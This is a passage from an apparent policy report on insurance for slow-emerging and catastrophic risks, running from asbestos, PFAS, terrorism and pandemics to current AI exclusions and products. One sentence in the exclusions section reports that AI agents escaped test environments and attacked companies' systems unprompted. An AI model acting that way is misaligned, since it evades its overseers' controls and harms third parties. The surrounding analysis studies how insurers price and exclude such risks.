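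Such revisions contributed to heavy losses at Lloyd's, whose investors, called names, had pledged all their personal wealth to back its policies. The market lost about £8 billion on its business for 1988 to 1992. In 1991 alone it lost more than £2 billion, including £1 billion added to reserves for old policies, mainly for asbestos disease and American pollution, according to The Independent. Eisenhammer's *Equitas day* reports that the number of active names fell from 34,000 in 1988 to just over 12,000 by the time Equitas took over the old claims. Asbestos caused only part of the losses. Lloyd's also paid for an unusual run of natural disasters, and its underwriters had reinsured one another so heavily that the same losses kept coming back to them.

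### One injury under two kinds of policy

Most of the asbestos claims fell on occurrence policies. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy year, even if the victim sues decades later. A claims-made policy covers claims that victims bring during the policy year, usually only for harm done after a set "retroactive date". The difference hardly matters for a car crash, but it determines who pays for the shipyard worker's claim. For simplicity, the table treats all the harm to him as done in 1966.

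| Situation in 1996 | Occurrence policy from 1966 | Claims-made policy renewed every year |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers still cover asbestos | The 1966 insurer pays, up to the 1966 limit | The 1996 insurer pays, up to the 1996 limit |
| Insurers began excluding asbestos in the 1980s | The 1966 insurer pays | The company bears the claim |
| The company closed in 1980 | The 1966 insurer may still pay | No policy is in force |
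| The 1966 insurer has failed | The company bears most of the claim | The 1996 insurer pays |

Under the occurrence form, inflation can also leave the buyer with too little cover. American consumer prices rose almost fivefold between 1966 and 1996, so a limit that looked generous when the company bought it might pay for only a few victims thirty years later. Still, the 1966 insurer could not withdraw the cover when it learned what asbestos did, even though the policy neither named nor excluded asbestos.

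Under the claims-made form, the insurer can change its terms every year. When the first few workers sue, it raises the next year's premium or adds an exclusion, and the company bears the cost of later claims from the thousands of workers who have already breathed in the dust but not yet fallen ill. The insurer can price much more accurately, since an underwriter in 1996 needs to forecast only the claims made in 1996. But the company has paid premiums for thirty years and has no cover for harm it did in the first year. A company that stops trading can buy an extension for late claims, but it usually lasts a few years, which is far too short for mesothelioma.

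The claims-made form solves the insurer's pricing problem by shifting the risk of late claims back to the policyholder. In home insurance terms, the policyholder bears the premium risk, but here the premium jumps because of something the policyholder did decades ago and cannot undo.

### Why the price does not learn

A liability premium is supposed to charge careless firms more than careful ones, but an underwriter can only do this if their claims records differ. In 1966 an asbestos factory that controlled its dust had much the same claims record as one that did not, because almost nobody had yet sued either. The companies sometimes knew more than their insurers. In letters from the 1930s that lawyers later found, asbestos executives discussed the health danger.

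An insurer that underestimates claims from slowly emerging harm cannot discover the mistake from its own accounts until the claims arrive. Suppose it collects $10 million a year in liability premiums and sets aside $7 million of that, expecting this sum plus interest to cover all future claims, when the right sum is $20 million. If the claims take thirty years to arrive, the insurer reports a profit of $3 million a year while it is really losing $10 million a year. By the time it triples its price, it has sold thirty years of policies at the old one.

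During those thirty years the mistake helps the insurer win customers from any competitor that sets aside $20 million. The insurer also pays its underwriters bonuses on profits that do not exist, and they will have retired by the time the claims come in. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* lists underpricing to win market share among the failures that critics of the insurance industry have documented. An honest underwriter can make the same mistake, and an outsider could not tell from the accounts whether it was deliberate.

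These errors eventually appear in the accounts, many at once. In the early 2000s, American liability insurers had to add heavily to their reserves for earlier years, often because of asbestos and pollution. Dyson cites that period as a warning about recent results. In the broad category that includes general liability, claims amounted to 68% of premiums in 2025, the highest share in 21 years. That figure is partly an estimate, since many of the claims from 2025 have yet to arrive.

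### Firms that plan to be gone

The company in the example has so far been careless or ignorant, but Swanson and Mason (1998), in *Long Tail Risks and Endogenous Liabilities*, describe a worse case, in which the owners plan from the start to be out of business before the claims arrive. They call this "looting", a term they take from the economists George Akerlof and Paul Romer's work on owners who bankrupted American savings banks for profit.

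The argument rests on limited liability, the rule that a company's owners can lose what they have put into it but no more. In a simplified form of their model, an owner's payoff is

V = R₁ + max(0, R₂ − D)

R₁ is what the owner takes out of the firm early, R₂ is what the firm still holds when the claims arrive, and D is the damage it then owes. Suppose the owner of a waste dump can earn $5 million in five years. Twenty years later the chemicals will leak and cost $50 million to clean up. If the owner keeps the $5 million in the firm, the claims use up all of it and the owner's payoff, V, is zero. If the owner withdraws the money and dissolves the firm, V is $5 million. Society loses $45 million overall, and the dump exists only because somebody else will pay for the cleanup.

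Dissolving the firm protects its owners because their liability for its debts ends long before the leak. The law professors Hansmann and Kraakman note in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* that American states commonly hold shareholders liable for a dissolved company's debts for only three to five years.

According to Swanson and Mason, an industry is vulnerable only if harm is slow to appear, companies lose little by walking away, and there is no cheap way to prevent the harm. An oil company with rigs and tankers earns too much from staying in business to abandon it, and a company with a valuable brand would lose the brand. Early American dump operators often had little more than a lease on farmland. If prevention were cheap, companies would do better to prevent the harm and keep trading. Lining a pit with plastic or clay mostly delayed the leak, which made looting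 easier. Swanson and Mason cite an estimate of 10,000 abandoned waste sites in the United States.

Swanson and Mason argue that a yearly premium cannot fix this. An owner who plans to dissolve the firm has no reason to buy cover for later years. If the law requires that cover, the insurer will base the premium on damage from past dumps, and the owner can respond by accepting more dangerous waste at higher fees. The owner can do this at any finite premium, and a very high premium drives out honest operators. Insurers normally control such behaviour by leaving the customer with part of each loss, but a firm that no longer exists cannot pay its share. Swanson and Mason therefore want the state to monitor these firms' capital while they are still operating, which is one of the remedies for judgment-proof firms, those unable to pay for all the harm they could cause.

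In a milder version of this, a large company moves its hazardous work into a small one with few assets to lose. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this pattern around the early 1970s, when American liability rules became tougher. Using regressions on the entry of small firms between 1967 and 1980, they found that small companies had multiplied fastest in hazardous industries, relative to the general trend. They concluded that firms were shedding long-term hazards to escape liability.

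Hansmann and Kraakman note that the data do not show how many of the new firms were subsidiaries of larger ones, so the link to large companies shedding risk is an inference. The US government also introduced new workplace and pollution rules in the 1970s, which may have favoured small firms for other reasons.

Later work on chemical spills partly supports the idea. In *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, Alberini and Austin (1999) compared American states from 1987 to 1995, as more of them adopted strict liability, which makes a polluter pay for a clean-up even if it took proper care. Their results were consistent with firms passing riskier processes to smaller companies partly sheltered from liability, a practice they thought widespread. In a later version of the paper, Austin and Alberini (2001) still found signs that small firms specialized in riskier work, but reported that the law had not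 necessarily increased the number of small firms.

In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted the production of a pesticide, Kepone, to a small firm run by two former Allied employees. The firm contaminated its plant and illegally discharged Kepone into the James River. The American environmental regulator fined it $3.8 million, but by then the firm was worth $32. Regulators caught the contamination within about two years, while the firm still existed. If the harm had taken as long to appear as asbestos disease does, the owners would have had decades to leave the business.

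### The liability crisis of the 1980s

In the mid-1980s, American liability insurers seemed to discover many years of underpricing at once. General liability premiums roughly tripled within about three years, and some businesses and towns could not find cover at any price. In Minnesota, insurers announced that they would stop selling pollution cover because a new state law had widened liability for hazardous waste, including for past conduct, in ways they said they could not quantify. Under this pressure, legislators nearly repealed parts of the law.

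One explanation is that courts and legislatures had made more harms compensable. Viscusi's *Liability* gives the example of small private aircraft, whose accident rates fell steadily while their makers' liability costs rose sharply. Victims or their families sued the manufacturer in 90% of crashes, although pilot error caused 85% of accidents. By the 1990s the industry had almost stopped production. Zeckhauser's *Insurance and Catastrophes* (1995) calls this "liability revolution" a catastrophe that human activity built up over many years. A hazard rate can thus rise because the law changes, even when the physical danger stays the same.

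Others blamed the insurers' finances. In the early 1980s, high interest rates let insurers charge less for liability cover, because they could invest the premiums for years before paying claims. To pay a $1 claim in ten years, an insurer needs 32 cents today at 12% interest and 46 cents at 8%. Ten-year American government bond yields fell by about four percentage points between 1984 and 1986, which alone would justify charging 44% more to cover such a claim. The economist Ralph Winter argued that a shortage of insurance capital made premiums rise more sharply, much as Keys and Mulder later found for home insurance.

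A third theory was that insurers had colluded. Nineteen states sued American insurers and London reinsurers, accusing them of conspiring to change the standard liability policy. The alleged changes included moving from occurrence to claims-made terms and removing pollution cover. In 1993 the Supreme Court let much of the case go ahead, and the parties later settled.

Interest rates and capital probably explain the timing best, since two decades of expanding liability law cannot easily account for a sudden jump. They explain less well why insurers stopped covering some risks altogether. Pollution cover was hit hardest, and new laws had just made past pollution expensive. In 1986 the standard American liability policy gained a broad pollution exclusion. Buyers kept the occurrence form for most general liability, but the claims-made form became normal for professional errors and, later, for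 cyber risk.

### PFAS, the current case

PFAS are thousands of synthetic chemicals that manufacturers have used since the 1940s in products such as non-stick pans, stain-resistant fabrics and firefighting foam. They hardly break down in nature, and research links some of them to kidney cancer and other diseases. In 2023 3M, one of the largest producers, agreed to pay American water suppliers more than $10 billion. In August 2025 DuPont and two related companies, Chemours and Corteva, settled with New Jersey for up to $2 billion. Most of this money is for cleaning water and land. Claims from people who have fallen ill are at an earlier stage.

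Insurers responded to PFAS faster than they had responded to asbestos. In 2023 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, issued optional clauses that exclude PFAS from general liability policies, and many insurers now add one at renewal. As a result, a company that releases PFAS in 2026 may have no cover for the harm, whenever the claim comes. The clauses do not affect older occurrence policies, so manufacturers are again searching their archives for these, especially those from before the pollution exclusion of 1986, and arguing with insurers over whether a leaking chemical counts as pollution.

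Insurers' reserves do not yet reflect a new wave of claims on the scale of asbestos. In AM Best's figures for 2024, reserves for environmental claims of all kinds fell 3% to $4.5 billion, and the estimated eventual cost stayed at $46 billion. AM Best's published summary gives no separate figure for PFAS. Insurers may expect their exclusions to hold, or the claims may not have reached them yet. Reserves were also low in the asbestos years, and the eventual bill was very large.

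### AI harms with a long tail

The AI harm most like asbestos would be a slow injury to users. Suppose that years of reliance on a chatbot companion damaged the social development of some teenagers. The harm would appear gradually, affect only some users, and have other possible causes, all features that Hiller describes. Families have already sued AI developers over mental harm, but those injuries appeared quickly enough for the families to connect them with the product. An insurer that sells an occurrence policy this year might have to pay for the slower kind in the 2040s. Shipyards kept no record of who breathed in which fibres, so claimants against AI developers should have better evidence if the developers keep records of conversations for that long.

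A flaw can also lie hidden in a system for years before it causes harm. If an AI program writes faulty control software for a chemical plant in 2026 and the fault causes an explosion in 2036, an occurrence policy from 2026 would normally not cover the injuries, because they happened after it expired. The 2036 policy would, if it did not exclude AI. Insurers could reprice every year in between, but without an incident they would have no particular reason to do so. The developer might also have closed by 2036.

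Swanson and Mason's conditions suggest which AI companies might deliberately leave later claims unpaid. The largest developers have little reason to loot, because they would lose their brands and data centres by walking away, although they too could cause more damage than they can pay for. A small firm that rents computing power, sells an AI product for a few years and owns almost nothing looks more like the operator of a waste dump on leased farmland, but it would fit the conditions only if the harm took years to surface.

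Claims after a sudden disaster would arrive much sooner. If an AI system shut down a power grid or helped someone release a pathogen, losses would start within hours or weeks, and policyholders would file claims soon afterwards under policies still in force. Lawyers might argue for years about who was responsible, but insurers would know at once that something had gone wrong, and their problem would be the number of claims arriving together.

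## Pandemic and terrorism cover before and after the first great loss

The September 11 attacks and the COVID-19 pandemic led to a rush of claims under many kinds of policy, and insurers had charged nothing for much of the risk. When the policies came up for renewal, they excluded terrorism and pandemics, and businesses that still wanted cover found it scarce or very expensive.

### Terrorism cover at no charge

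Until September 2001, standard American commercial policies covered terrorist attacks without mentioning them. Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther (2018), in *A Successful (Yet Somewhat Untested) Case of Disaster Financing*, report that actuaries did not price the risk. Insurers held no reserves for it either, and Hartwig (2002), in *September 11, 2001*, notes that American law gave them no tax relief for money set aside before a loss.

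American insurers continued to provide terrorism cover at no extra charge even though they knew that terrorists attacked buildings. In 1993 Islamist militants set off a truck bomb under the World Trade Center, which cost insurers $510 million by Hartwig's figure. In London, Irish Republican Army bombs had driven international reinsurers out of the market, and the British government had agreed to back a terrorism pool.

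Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther's explanation is that insurers treat an extreme event as too unlikely to worry about until it has cost them a great deal. The early attacks were small losses for insurers. Hurricane Andrew had cost them about thirty times as much as the 1993 bombing, just a year earlier. The federal building bombed in Oklahoma City in 1995 belonged to the government, which insured itself. Competition probably mattered too, since an insurer that began charging for terrorism cover in 1994 would have been competing with rivals that included it free.

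The men who bombed the World Trade Center in 1993 meant to bring a tower down. An underwriter who priced the attack by that intention would have reached a very different figure from one who priced it by the claims. This near miss was public, thoroughly investigated and at the same site as the 2001 attack, yet it did not change the price of terrorism cover. That is discouraging for AI underwriters, who may have little other than near misses to learn from.

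### The loss of 2001

The September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion in 2001 dollars, or roughly $60 billion today according to Insurance Business' *How 9/11 rewired American insurance*. Claims arrived together under property, business interruption, aviation, liability, life and workers' compensation policies. Some of these lines had never had a catastrophe before.

The industry survived because nearly 120 insurers and reinsurers around the world shared the loss. By July 2002, only one reinsurer had failed. Insurers briefly considered refusing to pay by arguing that the attacks were acts of war, which almost every policy excludes, but decided that the argument would probably fail in court.

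Buffett, whose company Berkshire was among those that paid, later called the free terrorism cover "foolish" and "a huge mistake". Berkshire soon began selling the cover separately, at a high price and with tight limits. From the insurers' side, this supports the case he later made for one-year policies, because they had missed the risk completely but took the loss and changed their terms within months.

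### How the cover disappeared

Reinsurers were the first to withdraw terrorism cover. About 70% of their annual contracts were due to expire on January 1, 2002, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). Hillman (2002), testifying for the congressional watchdog GAO in *Terrorism Insurance*, could not confirm that share but found that most contracts did expire then. Because regulators do not approve reinsurance terms, reinsurers could exclude terrorism from the new contracts.

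Insurers that sold directly to businesses needed permission from state regulators to exclude terrorism, and generally had to wait for each policy to expire. For up to a year, they carried a risk that their reinsurers had stopped sharing. By late February 2002, 45 states had approved a standard exclusion that let an insurer pay nothing if an attack caused more than $25 million of damage in total. Regulators accepted this low threshold because a $25 million loss would have threatened the solvency of 886 insurers, about 44% of those selling commercial cover. Workers' compensation still had to cover terrorism, and about 30 states required insurers to pay for fires whatever the cause.

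Airlines' policies let insurers cancel war and terrorism cover before renewal at seven days' notice, and the insurers gave that notice on September 17. FlightGlobal reported that insurers offered new cover of up to $50 million, while the banks and leasing companies that owned many of the aircraft required at least $1 billion.

The table compares what some buyers paid before and after the attacks. The airport's figures come from Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther, the airlines' from FlightGlobal and the property owners' from Hillman.

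| Buyer | Before the attacks | After the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| O'Hare Airport, Chicago | $125,000 a year for $750 million of terrorism cover | $6.9 million a year for $150 million |
| Airlines | About 2 cents a passenger for war and terrorism cover | $1.25 a passenger for at most $50 million |
| Owner of over 100 East Coast buildings | $1 million a year for $300 million per property, terrorism included | $5 million without terrorism, plus $1.1 million for $75 million of terrorism cover |
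| Owner of one East Coast office building | $60,000 a year for $80 million, terrorism included | $800,000 for terrorism alone, with a limit far below what the lender required |

O'Hare's premium per dollar of cover rose about 276-fold, but insurers need not have thought an attack was that much more likely. At the 10% return on capital used earlier, $69 million of capital would account for the entire $6.9 million premium, even if the insurers thought an attack almost impossible. If the new premium had equalled the expected loss, it would have implied a 1-in-22 chance each year of an attack that used up the whole limit, compared with 1 in 6,000 before.

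Uncertainty about the probability also raises prices, but by far too little to explain the jump. In a 1993 survey that Michel-Kerjan and Kunreuther cite, underwriters asked for 1.43 to 1.77 times as much to cover a factory against an earthquake when its probability and cost were ambiguous as when they were not. Most of the 276-fold increase came from the old price being so close to zero and from the sudden shortage of capital.

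### Airlines and building sites

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* blames insurers' withdrawal of cover for grounding commercial aviation. The withdrawal did threaten to ground airlines, but the two-day grounding in the United States came before the insurers' notice, and most governments agreed to cover losses above $50 million before the private cover ran out.

Property insurance had no such rescue at first. Lenders usually require a borrower to insure the building that secures the loan, and many now insisted that the policy include terrorism. A New York contractor could not start a 30-storey apartment building because its bank would not lend without terrorism cover, and no insurer would sell any. A buyer gave up on a building with $75 million in annual rent because terrorism cover would have cost $6 million a year, and the buyer had budgeted $750,000 for all the building's insurance. The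 owners of a Midwestern mall went to court after their lender bought a $100 million terrorism policy for the property and billed them $750,000 for it.

Hillman collected these cases from firms that mostly wanted to stay anonymous, and GAO could not verify each case or estimate the effect on the whole economy. The cases still show that a shortage of cover can stop projects without a second attack. At the end of 2002 Congress created a federal backstop, and terrorism cover became widely available again at much lower prices.

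### Life insurers in the pandemic

Life insurers expected a pandemic sooner or later. They model excess deaths using records of past epidemics, including the influenza of 1918. European solvency rules require them to hold capital against a year in which 1.5 more people than usual die for every 1,000 insured. Between March and December 2020, the European Union recorded about 580,000 more deaths than usual, or 1.3 per 1,000 people.

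American life insurers paid about $90 billion in death benefits in 2020, roughly 15% more than in 2019 and the steepest yearly rise since 1918. But most people who died of COVID-19 were old, and older people tend to hold smaller life policies or none. Many life insurers also sell pensions, which cost them less when pensioners die early. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes that life insurers came through the pandemic fairly well.

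### Lockdowns and policy wording

Business interruption insurance replaces income when a firm has to close. It normally requires physical damage, such as a fire in the kitchen, but many British policies also covered an outbreak of disease within, say, 25 miles, or an order by the authorities to close. Insurers had in mind something like legionnaires' disease in a hotel. In March 2020 governments closed almost every restaurant, theatre and hotel at once.

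Most British insurers refused to pay, so their regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, brought a test case against eight of them on behalf of policyholders. It chose 21 sample wordings, and the result affected about 370,000 policyholders. The insurers argued that a restaurant would have lost its income even without any COVID-19 cases nearby, because the government had closed the whole country. In January 2021 the Supreme Court rejected this argument. The judges reasoned that the government had acted because of all the cases together, so each case was equally a cause of the lockdown, and one case inside the 25 miles was enough.

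Under the ruling, a clause that insurers had priced for a local outbreak also covered a national one. As in the Keene asbestos case, a court decided what the policies covered after insurers had collected the premiums. By the end of 2022, insurers had paid British businesses more than £1 billion. Lloyd's expected its worldwide COVID-19 claims, many of them for cancelled events, to reach £6.2 billion before reinsurance.

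Elsewhere the outcome depended on small differences in wording. In June 2021 AXA offered 15,000 French restaurant clients €300 million, or about €20,000 each, to settle their claims, according to Reinsurance News. Australian insurers had excluded diseases listed under the Quarantine Act and kept renewing policies that cited it after parliament replaced the law in 2016. In November 2020 a court held that the outdated exclusion did not apply, but policyholders lost most of the later cases on other grounds. In August 2026 an appeal court ended the last two Australian class actions, against QBE and a Lloyd's syndicate, according to *Full Federal Court ends QBE and Lloyd's COVID business interruption class actions* (Romero, 2026).

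American insurers mostly won the lawsuits over COVID losses. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, the Insurance Services Office had drafted a virus exclusion, which many policies contained by 2020. Other policies required physical loss or damage, and most courts held that a virus does not damage a building. North Carolina's Supreme Court disagreed in 2024, but Rabb (2026) reports in *Despite 2024 Ruling, Appeals Court Won't Budge in Golden Corral COVID Case* that an appeals court kept to its earlier view in July 2026, in a case involving the restaurant chain.

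### Why a foreseen pandemic still strains pooling

Clearer wording would have prevented the disputes, but it would not have made lockdowns easy to insure. An insurer can pay for a hurricane in Florida with premiums from Ohio and Japan, where the weather was calm that year. In 2020, businesses in Florida, Ohio and Japan all lost income in the same months. Cyber insurers also had more claims, as criminals exploited the move to remote work. Share prices fell by about a third between February and March, so insurers' investments lost value as claims arrived.

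The losses were also very large. In spring 2020, an American insurers' association estimated that closures were costing small firms between $255 billion and $431 billion a month. The association had reason to choose high figures because it was lobbying against bills that would have made insurers pay. But American home, car and business insurers had only about $800 billion of capital in total, which would have lasted two or three months at that rate.

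The International Association of Insurance Supervisors' *The role of insurance supervisors in multi-stakeholder approaches to address pandemic protection* (2022) treats pandemic business interruption as a risk that is hard to diversify. The size of the loss also depends on what governments close and for how long, which records of past epidemics cannot predict. The Geneva Association's *In the pandemic, insurers can absorb customer health and life claims* (2020) similarly concludes that insurers can model and spread the cost of illness and death but cannot absorb the cost of lockdowns.

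The German reinsurer Munich Re (2026) cites forecasts of a nearly one-in-three chance of another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 within ten years, or about 4% a year. A policy that pays £100,000 in such a pandemic therefore has an expected loss of about £4,000 a year. If every policy pays out in the same event, the insurer needs close to £100,000 of capital for each one, and a 10% return on that capital adds nearly £10,000 to the annual price. By this rough calculation, the customer would have to pay about £14,000 a year, before expenses, for £100,000 of cover.

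A reinsurer that also covers earthquakes and hurricanes can charge less for pandemic cover, because the same capital can back all three risks. That advantage shrinks as it sells more pandemic cover. The reinsurer also cannot build up a fund from one customer's premiums over 25 years when the customer may leave after any year.

### Pandemic cover in 2025 and 2026

Ordinary business policies now mostly exclude pandemics. After a hantavirus outbreak on a cruise ship in May, Insurance Times (2026) asked insurers and brokers how ready they were for a pandemic. Kate Pert of the broker Marsh said that exclusions were widespread, that many reinsurance contracts limited or excluded pandemic losses, and that realistic prices could make cover unaffordable for small firms. She thought private insurers could not fully absorb another COVID-19.

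Businesses can buy separate pandemic cover, most of it parametric, meaning it pays an agreed sum when a defined event happens, whatever the buyer loses. Gallagher's *Pandemic business interruption insurance* describes a British policy, underwritten by Munich Re, with premiums from £5,000. It pays within 30 days once the World Health Organization has declared an international emergency and the British authorities have imposed restrictions. Another broker's product, AssuredPartners' *Pandemic Insurance*, pays its full limit on the same triggers. In October 2025, the property company Phoenix Mills became the first business in India with parametric pandemic cover, according to Reinsurance News. In February 2026, Munich Re's syndicate at Lloyd's launched a consortium of insurers to sell such policies more widely.

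These contracts avoid much of the argument over wording and fix the insurer's largest possible loss in advance. They do less to reduce premium risk. The AssuredPartners policy lasts a year, so an insurer that saw a dangerous virus spreading could raise the price or refuse to renew. A business whose policy expired early in a long pandemic might have no cover for the rest of it.

### Do insurers price the risks they know about?

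Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI systems, argues from such cases in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers competently price "known unknowns", the risks they recognize but cannot measure precisely, but fail badly on "unknown unknowns", the risks they have not considered at all. Life insurers' experience of COVID-19 and the records of cyber and nuclear insurers support the first claim, and September 11 and the lockdowns support the second.

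The history fits the second half of the rule less well. Insurers had paid for a terrorist attack on the World Trade Center in 1993, eight years before the towers fell. American insurers had excluded viruses since 2006, the World Bank had issued pandemic bonds in 2017, and Munich Re was selling epidemic cover to businesses before COVID-19. Munich Re's Gunther Kraut told Insurance Times that demand for it was "muted", so some of the gap in cover came from buyers who did not want to pay. Insurers had considered terrorism and pandemics, but not an attack that would cost them over sixty times as much as the 1993 bombing, or the possibility that a disease clause in a restaurant's policy could cover a national shutdown. This makes the rule less comforting, because insurers can identify a risk without knowing its size or every policy it could affect.

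Insurers' good record on known risks is also uncertain. Trout points out that American cyber insurers paid only 32.4% of their premiums in claims in 2017, although the NotPetya attack that year cost insurers about $3 billion. But much of that cost fell on property insurers. The drug company Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion under property policies that did not clearly exclude cyberattacks. NotPetya was partly another case of silent cover, and the cyber insurers' accounts do not show whether they had priced it correctly.

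Trout acknowledges that exclusions and limits also account for part of the success. Cyber policies exclude many of the worst scenarios or pay only a small amount for them, and nuclear insurers stop at a fixed limit. Because insurers have priced only the risk they agreed to keep, their results are weak evidence of how they would price the rest. A few profitable years also couldn't show whether insurers had priced a rare event correctly.

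The history of terrorism cover suggests that insurers could know about AI risk for years and still charge nothing for it until a very large loss, although Trout's rule might suggest that they will price it well because they have heard of it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, whose lead author is Trout, warns that an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion if it set off a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. This very rough estimate comes from cyberattack scenarios. The report advises insurers to begin excluding the catastrophic AI losses that they now cover silently, as a signal to everyone else to prepare. Exclusions would spare insurers an unpriced loss, but they would also create a shortage of cover like the one that followed 2001, before a disaster had pushed any government to step in.

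## How insurers cover and exclude AI risk today

Insurers excluded terrorism only after the attacks of 2001, but they have begun to exclude AI before any comparable disaster. These exclusions are not yet widespread. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that in March 2026 over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was still silent cover, meaning policies that neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. Most of this exposure was in cyber, professional, general and directors' liability policies. A few insurers also sell explicit AI cover, with low limits.

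### Claims under older policies

Suppose an accountant relies on an AI program that misreads a tax rule, and the client sues. The accountant's professional liability policy covers negligent advice and does not mention AI, so the insurer would normally pay as it would if the accountant had misread the rule. If a company's chatbot leaks customer records, the company would probably claim under its cyber policy.

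Insurers are widely exposed to AI risk because most of their customers now use AI. *The Cyber Insurance Industry's AI Blind Spot* (Phillips, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey in which 88% of organizations reported using AI regularly. American consumers filed about 800 AI-related lawsuits in 2025, up 140% from 2024.

Annual repricing would eventually account for part of this risk. If AI makes accountants' mistakes more frequent or more expensive, claims rise and insurers raise premiums the next year. But an insurer that does not record whether AI played a part in each claim will raise the premium for every accountant, including those who never use it. It also cannot see how many of its policyholders depend on the same AI model.

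Underwriters may also overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites a survey of the Lloyd's Market Association's members in which nearly half believed that their policyholders managed it adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. The gap suggests overconfidence, but the surveys asked different questions. "Adequate" is a lower bar than "mature", and agents are harder to govern than AI in general. Lloyd's underwriters may also insure better-run firms than average, although according to the report this probably does not explain the whole difference.

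### The new exclusions

The Insurance Services Office introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. Form CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI. The last category includes defamation and some copyright claims. Form CG 40 48 removes only the cover for personal and advertising injury, and CG 35 08 applies to separate product liability policies. The definition of generative AI is broad. Lyons (2026) explains in *Arising Out of AI?* that it includes any machine-based system that has learned from data and can create content or responses, including text, images and computer code.

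Some insurers have written their own exclusions. In late 2025, W. R. Berkley filed what the trade calls an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors', professional and fiduciary liability. Leung and colleagues also list filings by AIG, Great American, Cincinnati Financial, Philadelphia and Frederick Mutual. Some insurers of architects and engineers have excluded AI-generated drawings, specifications and code since January 2026.

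State regulators have approved more than 80% of the AI exclusions insurers have requested. Gregory Allen warns in his CSIS paper that the industry's retreat from AI could slow innovation and adoption, and he proposes four policy measures to help the United States develop a strong AI insurance market. However, approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not require it to. No regulator publishes how many policies contain one, and in July *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) still described insurers as preparing to exclude AI. The share of policyholders who have lost cover could therefore be much smaller than the approval rate suggests.

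Courts will have to decide how far the words "arising out of" reach. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated AI camera on a production line that passes a defective batch, so one error leads to thousands of identical claims. Underwriters have good reason to fear such a loss, but the camera only sorts good parts from bad, and it is debatable whether that counts as creating "responses".

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, objects to broad exclusions for this reason. He told investors in October that they could create "real confusion and uncertainty", and that AI had led to very few claims so far, as Saini (2026) reported in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. His colleague Nick Studer said that AI mostly changes risks that insurers already cover, and that nobody will be able to separate its contribution from the other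 causes of a loss. If an engineer uses AI to check a calculation for a bridge that later cracks, an AI exclusion could leave the engineer without cover for an ordinary professional mistake.

Marsh makes its money by finding cover for businesses and has helped arrange insurance for self-driving cars on Uber, so it has a commercial interest in insurers staying in the market. Studer's argument is still strong for everyday errors, but it is weaker for losses that have no familiar equivalent. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their agents escaped controlled test environments and attacked companies' computer systems without being told to. A victim would probably claim under its cyber policy, but the policy was written with human attackers in mind.

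### What explicit AI cover pays for

Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. For example, a company might promise customers that its software will catch 95% of faulty parts. If the rate falls to 90%, the company compensates its customers, and Munich Re reimburses the company. The insured event is easy to measure, and Munich Re caps its exposure on each promise.

Most other products are newer. The table draws on Leung and colleagues' catalogue, which gives limits for only some of them.

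| Seller | Start | What the product covers |
|---|---|---|
| Axa XL | October 2024 | Generative AI risks, as an addition to a cyber policy |
| Armilla | April 2025 | Errors by AI models and failures of AI agents, up to $25 million since January 2026 |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | July 2025 | AI agents' false statements, copyright infringement and data leaks, up to $50 million |
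| Coalition | December 2025 | The cost of responding to a deepfake, a faked recording of a real person |
| Testudo | January 2026 | AI liability of medium-sized companies |
| HSB, part of Munich Re | March 2026 | AI liability of small businesses |

Armilla, AIUC and Testudo are agencies: they design and sell the policies, while insurers, many of them at Lloyd's, pay the claims.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes present products as expensive, scarce and often narrow, and says the largest corporate users of AI would need limits of $500 million to $5 billion. According to the paper, policies worth billions of dollars are achievable by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects exclusions to increase demand, as companies try to buy back the cover they have lost.

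Sharkey and Abraham are less worried in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*. They point out that silent cover already pays for AI liability, and they expect explicit cover to grow from a very small base, as cyber insurance did. They put the US cyber insurance market at $16.5 billion, but *Underwriting the Agent Economy* puts the global market at about $16 billion.

Cyber insurance took about three decades to reach its present size, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that it still covers only 1% to 10% of all cyber losses. If AI insurance grows in the same way, insurers will leave most AI losses uncovered for many years, even if they consider the market a success.

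### A map of covered and excluded threats

Leung and colleagues tried to establish which AI threats insurers now cover and which they exclude. They compared 55 threats, most of them from catalogues that security researchers maintain, with 26 insurance items: 14 explicit AI products, six older types of policy and six exclusions. For each of the 1,430 pairs, three people independently judged from public documents whether the item covered the threat, excluded it, was silent on it, or took no visible position. Where they disagreed, they discussed the evidence and chose the more cautious reading.

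They found a visible position in 461 product-threat pairs. The product covered the threat in 243 (53%), was silent on it in 127 (28%) and excluded it in 91 (20%). IP infringement was among the most widely covered threats. No product explicitly covered "shadow AI", which is employees' use of AI tools that their company has not approved.

These shares are consistent with the estimate that over 90% of exposure is silent, because each pair counts once however many policies the insurer has sold, and far more companies hold an ordinary cyber policy than a specialist AI one. The researchers accepted marketing claims as evidence, counting a threat as covered if a product page named it, so they describe 53% as an upper bound. They counted exclusions cautiously, treating the standard January 2026 exclusion as removing only three of the 55 threats, although a literal reading would remove many more.

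In a follow-up, the researchers compared the map with 3,054 publicly reported AI incidents. Seven products covered model drift, in which a system gradually loses accuracy as the world departs from its training data, but the researchers found no recorded incident of it. Only three covered deepfake fraud, the most frequent recent threat. Companies rarely publicize a slow loss of accuracy, so drift may be more common than the records show. Even so, insurers seem to have first covered the losses they could define and measure, rather than the most frequent ones.

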